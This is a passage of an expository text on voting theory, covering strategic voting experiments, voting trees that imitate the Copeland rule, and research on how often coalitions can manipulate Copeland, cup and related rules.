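Committee members in laboratory experiments do not always look ahead when they vote. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) assigned preferences to their subjects and had them vote on a fixed sequence of two-way choices. The subjects at first considered only the two options in front of them, but they voted more strategically with experience. Keeping the same preferences from one meeting to the next encouraged strategic voting more than telling the subjects how many voters of each type there were. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also tested voting under a simple agenda and found evidence that sophisticated voting is not universal. A chair facing an inexperienced committee would therefore do better to plan for sincere votes, but the same agenda could fail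 once the members had learned to look ahead.

### Voting trees that imitate Copeland

When voters look ahead under ((a,b),c), the result is the same as under sincere voting on ((a,c),(b,c)), where c appears twice. The first-round matches in the second tree determine who would win the original final if a or b reached it, and the last match is the choice between those two outcomes. A binary tree that may repeat candidates is called a voting tree. Srivastava and Trick (1996), in *Sophisticated voting rules*, call a voting rule sophisticated if some voting tree produces the rule's winner whenever all voters look ahead.

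According to *Voting Caterpillars*, by Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky, a voting tree that always elects a Copeland winner exists only when there are at most seven candidates. Moulin proved in 1986 that no such tree exists for eight or more, and Srivastava and Trick showed that one exists for seven.

The two elections in the table show why eight candidates are too many. In both, c beats five candidates (group A) and loses to the other two (group B), and everyone in group A beats everyone in group B. The elections differ only in the results of contests within group A.

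| Contests within the A group | Most wins in the A group | Wins for c | Most wins in the B group | Copeland winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate beats the other four | 6 | 5 | 2 | That candidate |
| Each candidate beats two others | 4 | 5 | 2 | c |

No voting tree can reproduce this change. When two members of the A group meet, it doesn't matter which one advances, because they all have the same results against everyone outside the group. Any tree therefore elects c in both elections or in neither, while Copeland elects c only in the second. Adding candidates who lose to all eight gives each of the eight the same number of extra wins, so the argument also holds for any larger number of candidates.

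A tree can still be designed to elect someone with many wins. With 1,024 candidates, a Copeland winner has at least 512 wins, but an ordinary balanced cup guarantees its winner only 10. In *Computing with voting trees*, Iglesias, Ince and Loh (2012) raised the guarantee for m candidates to roughly the square root of 2m, or 44 wins here.

They build their tree recursively, starting with a tree for n candidates whose winner always beats at least k others. When k + 1 more candidates join, they set one newcomer aside and apply the old tree to every group of n among the remaining n + k. At least k + 1 different candidates win these groups, because otherwise some group would contain none of the winners. The new tree matches this newcomer against each group's winner, then plays off the survivors. If the newcomer wins, it has beaten at least k + 1 candidates. Any other winner has beaten the newcomer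 and at least k candidates in their own group, so the guarantee rises to k + 1.

This is still far from the best known limit. Fischer and colleagues proved that no tree can always elect a candidate with at least three quarters of the Copeland winner's wins.

Repeating candidates in a voting tree can also prevent strong candidates from winning. Suppose every candidate that c beats also beats every candidate that beats c. With three candidates, this is the majority cycle in which c can win under Copeland + cup. When the number of candidates is a power of two and at least four, Iglesias and colleagues construct a voting tree under which such a candidate never wins, even if it loses to only one rival.

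## How often manipulation is possible

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show how many elections are hard to manipulate, how often a manipulation exists, or how often voters with limited information would find one. Even when the computation is easy, a manipulation may not exist. A coalition can quickly compute its best ballots for a cup with a known agenda, for example, but in many cups no false ballots would help it.

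### How large a coalition must be

If 10,000 outside voters each choose between a and c by tossing a fair coin, a's lead over c is a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1. Each term has variance 1, so the lead has variance 10,000 and standard deviation √10,000 = 100. A coalition can make either candidate win if it has more members than the size of the lead.

| Coalition size | Relative to outside voters | Chance of deciding the contest |
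|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 8% |
| 50 | 0.5% | about 38% |
| 100 | 1% | about 68% |
| 300 | 3% | about 99.7% |

With a million outside voters the standard deviation is 1,000, so the coalition needs more members but a smaller share of the electorate.

Xia and Conitzer proved a general version of this in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008). If n voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and the coalition has about n^p members with p below 1/2, the chance that it can manipulate is at most of order n^(p − 1/2), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Walsh's *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* lists Copeland among the rules covered. It also reports that if p is above 1/2 and all rankings are equally likely, the chance approaches 1, and a simple greedy procedure finds the ballots the coalition should cast.

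If every member of a coalition much larger than √n ranks candidate c first, their votes will almost certainly overturn every lead against c. Candidate c then becomes the Condorcet winner and wins under both Copeland and the cup, so the coalition does not need the exact ties and equal splits that make some elections hard.

Between these two cases, the coalition's size is a fixed multiple of √n. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* shows that the coalition's chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as that multiple grows. For smaller coalitions, Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, cites a lower bound under any Condorcet-consistent rule, including the cup and Copeland + cup, where a coalition of B members has a chance of success of at least order B/√n.

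A coalition of this size is powerful only when the candidates are evenly matched. If each outside voter prefers a to c with probability 51%, a's expected lead is 200 among 10,000 voters and 20,000 among a million. In the larger election, that lead is 20 standard deviations, so the coalition would need about 2% of the electorate rather than 0.1%.

### Exact counts for three candidates

In *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson calculated exact figures for Copeland and several other rules with three candidates, using two standard models of voters' opinions. Under impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the six rankings at random. Under impartial anonymous culture, every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely, which produces more lopsided elections.

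The table gives the results for 32 voters, with ties broken at random. The coalition can be any size but can include only voters who do not lose from the change. The last two columns are averages over the manipulable elections under impartial culture.

| Rule | Manipulable, impartial culture | Manipulable, anonymous culture | Smallest coalition | Interviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 24.7% | 9.0% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
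| Plurality | 76.8% | 29.5% | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Borda | 86.6% | 47.5% | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Veto | 45.0% | 49.9% | 1.6 | 6.2 |

The last column concerns an organiser who knows how many voters hold each ranking but not which voters they are. The organiser interviews voters in random order until those interviewed include a coalition that can succeed. Under Copeland this takes nine interviews on average, although a coalition of two would usually be enough. Copeland can be manipulated much less often than the other rules, but when it can, a coalition is no harder to assemble than under those rules.

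Copeland's low figures depend heavily on the random tie-break. Reyhani and colleagues found that no coalition can manipulate Copeland when the number of voters is odd. If a is the Condorcet winner and some voters with the ranking c > a > b create a majority cycle, the draw gives each candidate a 1/3 chance. These voters' chance of getting their first choice rises from 0 to 1/3, but so does their chance of getting their last choice. Reyhani and colleagues count a change as a gain only if, for every k, it does not reduce a voter's chance of getting one of their k favourite candidates. A voter who maximises average satisfaction would accept the gamble if they value a at less than the midpoint between b and c.

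With an even number of voters, a coalition can gain under this definition only if some pairwise contest is already tied. Such ties become rarer as the electorate grows, so the manipulable share falls towards zero. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025) studies such definitions for Copeland and other rules. Whether a rule that can return several winners is manipulable depends on how voters compare sets of winners and on what they know.

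If a fixed order settles ties, a coalition whose candidate comes first in that order can gain by creating a cycle, without gambling on the tie-break. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election* gives the limits for large electorates as 3/16 for Copeland, 7/24 for plurality and about 1/2 for Borda. *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation* (Favardin, Lepelley and Serais, 2002) likewise concluded that Borda is significantly more vulnerable than Copeland.

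### Overturning a Condorcet winner

Suppose candidate a is the Condorcet winner under sincere voting, and a coalition of voters who prefer c to a wants to elect c. They already rank c above a, so they cannot reverse that contest and need another candidate to beat a. With three candidates, they must move b above a to create the cycle in which b beats a, a beats c and c beats b. They cannot do this if more than half the voters rank a first. Even if they succeed, c needs a favourable tie-break or agenda, as in the earlier election compared under three agendas. A Condorcet winner who sits out the first match is safe from manipulation under both the cup and Copeland + cup.

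With more candidates, a cycle can make c the Copeland winner without a tie-break. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* uses the Perturbed Culture model, in which each voter adopts a common reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. With θ = 20%, a large electorate and the reference ranking a > c > x > y > z, candidate a beats every rival by about 60% to 40%.

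The 40% of voters who prefer c to a form the coalition. They all rank c first and a last, and half of them rank the others z > x > y and half y > z > x. Now the only voters who rank a above x are those who sincerely prefer a to both c and x. These are the 20% with the reference ranking and a third of the other 80%, or about 47% of all voters. So x beats a, and by the same calculation so do y and z.

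| Candidate | Wins with sincere votes | Wins after the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| y | 1 | 2 |
| z | 0 | 2 |

Candidate c gains no wins, but a loses three, and the cycle among x, y and z keeps each of them at two wins. With the same ballots, c also wins a cup unless a's first opponent is c. With only four candidates, c would have two wins and so would the winner between x and y, so the outcome could again depend on the tie-break.

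Candidate a is safe if, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters rank it above both, which makes it the resistant Condorcet winner described earlier. In the model this requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 > 1/2, or θ > 1/4. For Copeland with at least five candidates, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance that manipulation is possible approaches 1 if θ is below 1/4 and 0 if it is above.

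No Condorcet-consistent rule can have a higher threshold than Copeland's 1/4, so the cup and Copeland + cup are also safe above 1/4. Maximin has a threshold of 1/7. With five candidates, Borda's threshold is 1/2 and plurality's is 3/13. Plurality's is slightly lower than Copeland's, so Copeland loses the advantage it had over plurality in the three-candidate counts.

### Simulations on real ballots

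The same paper tests these predictions on two collections of real preferences. One covers 162 American elections, collected by FairVote, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. The other treats films as candidates and Netflix users' ratings as votes, giving 2,243 elections with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each. Elections in both collections have three to eleven candidates. The simulations break ties in voters' preferences at random, several times for each election, score a tied contest as half a win, and settle ties between candidates by a fixed order. The coalition may include everyone who prefers its candidate to the sincere winner.

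More than 99% of the elections in each collection have a Condorcet winner, but only 41% of the FairVote elections and 7% of the Netflix ones have a resistant Condorcet winner. Majority cycles are therefore rare when people vote sincerely, but coalitions could often create them. Resistant winners are more common in the FairVote elections largely because 37% of those elections have a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first, compared with 5% of the Netflix ones.

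Copeland was manipulable in nearly all elections with at least five candidates and no resistant Condorcet winner. Black's procedure and Slater's rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise results, have the same theoretical threshold as Copeland. Their manipulability rates were within 1 percentage point of Copeland's on the Netflix data and within 1 to 4 points on the FairVote data. The FairVote figure is a range because the software could not decide some elections, leaving about 4% undecided for Copeland.

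These rates measure how often a coalition could succeed if it could be of any size and coordinate perfectly while everyone else voted sincerely. In the five-candidate example above, the coalition needed two fifths of the electorate. The rates do not estimate how often real voters would succeed in manipulating an election.

### Learning to manipulate with limited information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how well a single voter can manipulate an election without seeing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose a ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's valuation of each candidate and one kind of summary of the election, such as first-place counts or the winner of every pairwise contest. The study covered eight voting rules.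 Neither Copeland nor the cup was among them, but five of the eight, including maximin and Black's procedure, always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists.

In two of the three models for generating preferences, sufficiently large networks could gain by manipulating under all eight rules when given only the winner of each pairwise contest. Adding the margins helped substantially only against Borda and Black's procedure. In the third model, voters and candidates are points in a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates. Even the best networks could not gain there by manipulating under maximin or two other Condorcet-consistent rules.

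Holliday and colleagues note that Condorcet winners are common in that third model. They conclude that opportunities for a voter to benefit by creating a cycle exist but are evidently rare and hard to learn to exploit. With more candidates, a fully informed voter had greater opportunities, but the networks achieved a smaller share of the possible gain.

These results are only indirect evidence about Copeland and the cup. Pairwise winners alone determine the result under both rules, if the agenda and tie-breaks are known. But a manipulator also needs to know which contests are close enough to reverse, which a list of winners does not show. The experiments also cover only one manipulator. A coalition large enough to overturn a Condorcet winner in a city election would need better information and a way to coordinate.

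### Is worst-case hardness a protection?

In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (2006), Conitzer and Sandholm argue that no reasonable rule can make most manipulations hard to find. They give a simple algorithm that works with any rule whose winner is easy to compute.

1. Choose any ballots for the coalition and compute the winner, w.
2. For each other candidate d, let every member rank d first and w last, and compute the winner again.
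3. Stop as soon as someone other than w wins.

The algorithm finds every candidate the coalition can elect if there are exactly two such candidates and if ranking d first and w last stops w from winning whenever d can win. With three candidates, the coalition needs to compute the winner at most three times.

Conitzer and Sandholm tested how often manipulable elections meet these conditions. They assumed that the candidates have a correct ranking and that each voter agrees with it on each pair with probability 60%. For each setting, they generated 1,000 manipulable elections, with one manipulator and three or five candidates, or five manipulators and three candidates. For Copeland, the share meeting both conditions approached 100% as the number of outside voters grew to 400. With one manipulator and completely random votes, it still rose above 70%.

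With three candidates and c winning ties for first place, Copeland alone is hard to manipulate only when c ties with both rivals, which is very unlikely by chance. If 10,000 outside voters with one vote each choose their rankings at random, the chance of both ties is at most about 1 in 15,000. In the example with outside ballots a > b > c and b > a > c, adding one more outside voter of any weight breaks both ties. The coalition can then determine whether manipulation is possible by considering only identical ballots.

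Walsh found something similar in experiments with the veto rule. Manipulation was hard when every outside voter vetoed c and the coalition had exactly twice their total weight. Adding one voter who voted at random, with a weight similar to a coalition member's, made it easy again. Walsh also reports Xia and Conitzer's result that, in random Copeland elections with at least five candidates, a randomly chosen false ballot succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n. A manipulator can try this without any calculation, though the chance of success is small when there are many voters.

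The main defence of hardness results is that they do not depend on a model of how people vote. Most of the frequency theorems assume that voters choose independently, but real voters follow parties and respond to the same campaigns. Walsh points out that these correlations could make manipulation very different in practice, and that theorems about ever larger electorates may be of little use for small ones. A legislature with a few disciplined parties has strongly correlated votes and unequal weights, but its seat counts are too small to make PARTITION slow to solve.

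When a coalition could elect any of three candidates, Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm can miss one of them, and no fast algorithm can handle all such elections for rules like Borda and veto unless P = NP. They call worst-case hardness a leaky barrier that is presumably better than none. Their algorithm also requires full knowledge of the ballots cast outside the coalition. For three-candidate Copeland elections, missing information and the difficulty of organising a coalition are probably much greater obstacles to manipulation than computation.

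A designer who wants a guarantee against manipulation can use a randomized rule instead. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a variant of Copeland that draws two candidates at random and elects the winner of their pairwise contest. Each candidate's probability of winning is proportional to its Copeland score. No voter can gain by lying, because it is best to support the candidate they prefer in whichever pair is drawn. But a Condorcet winner among m candidates wins with probability only 2/m, which is two thirds with three candidates and one fifth with ten.
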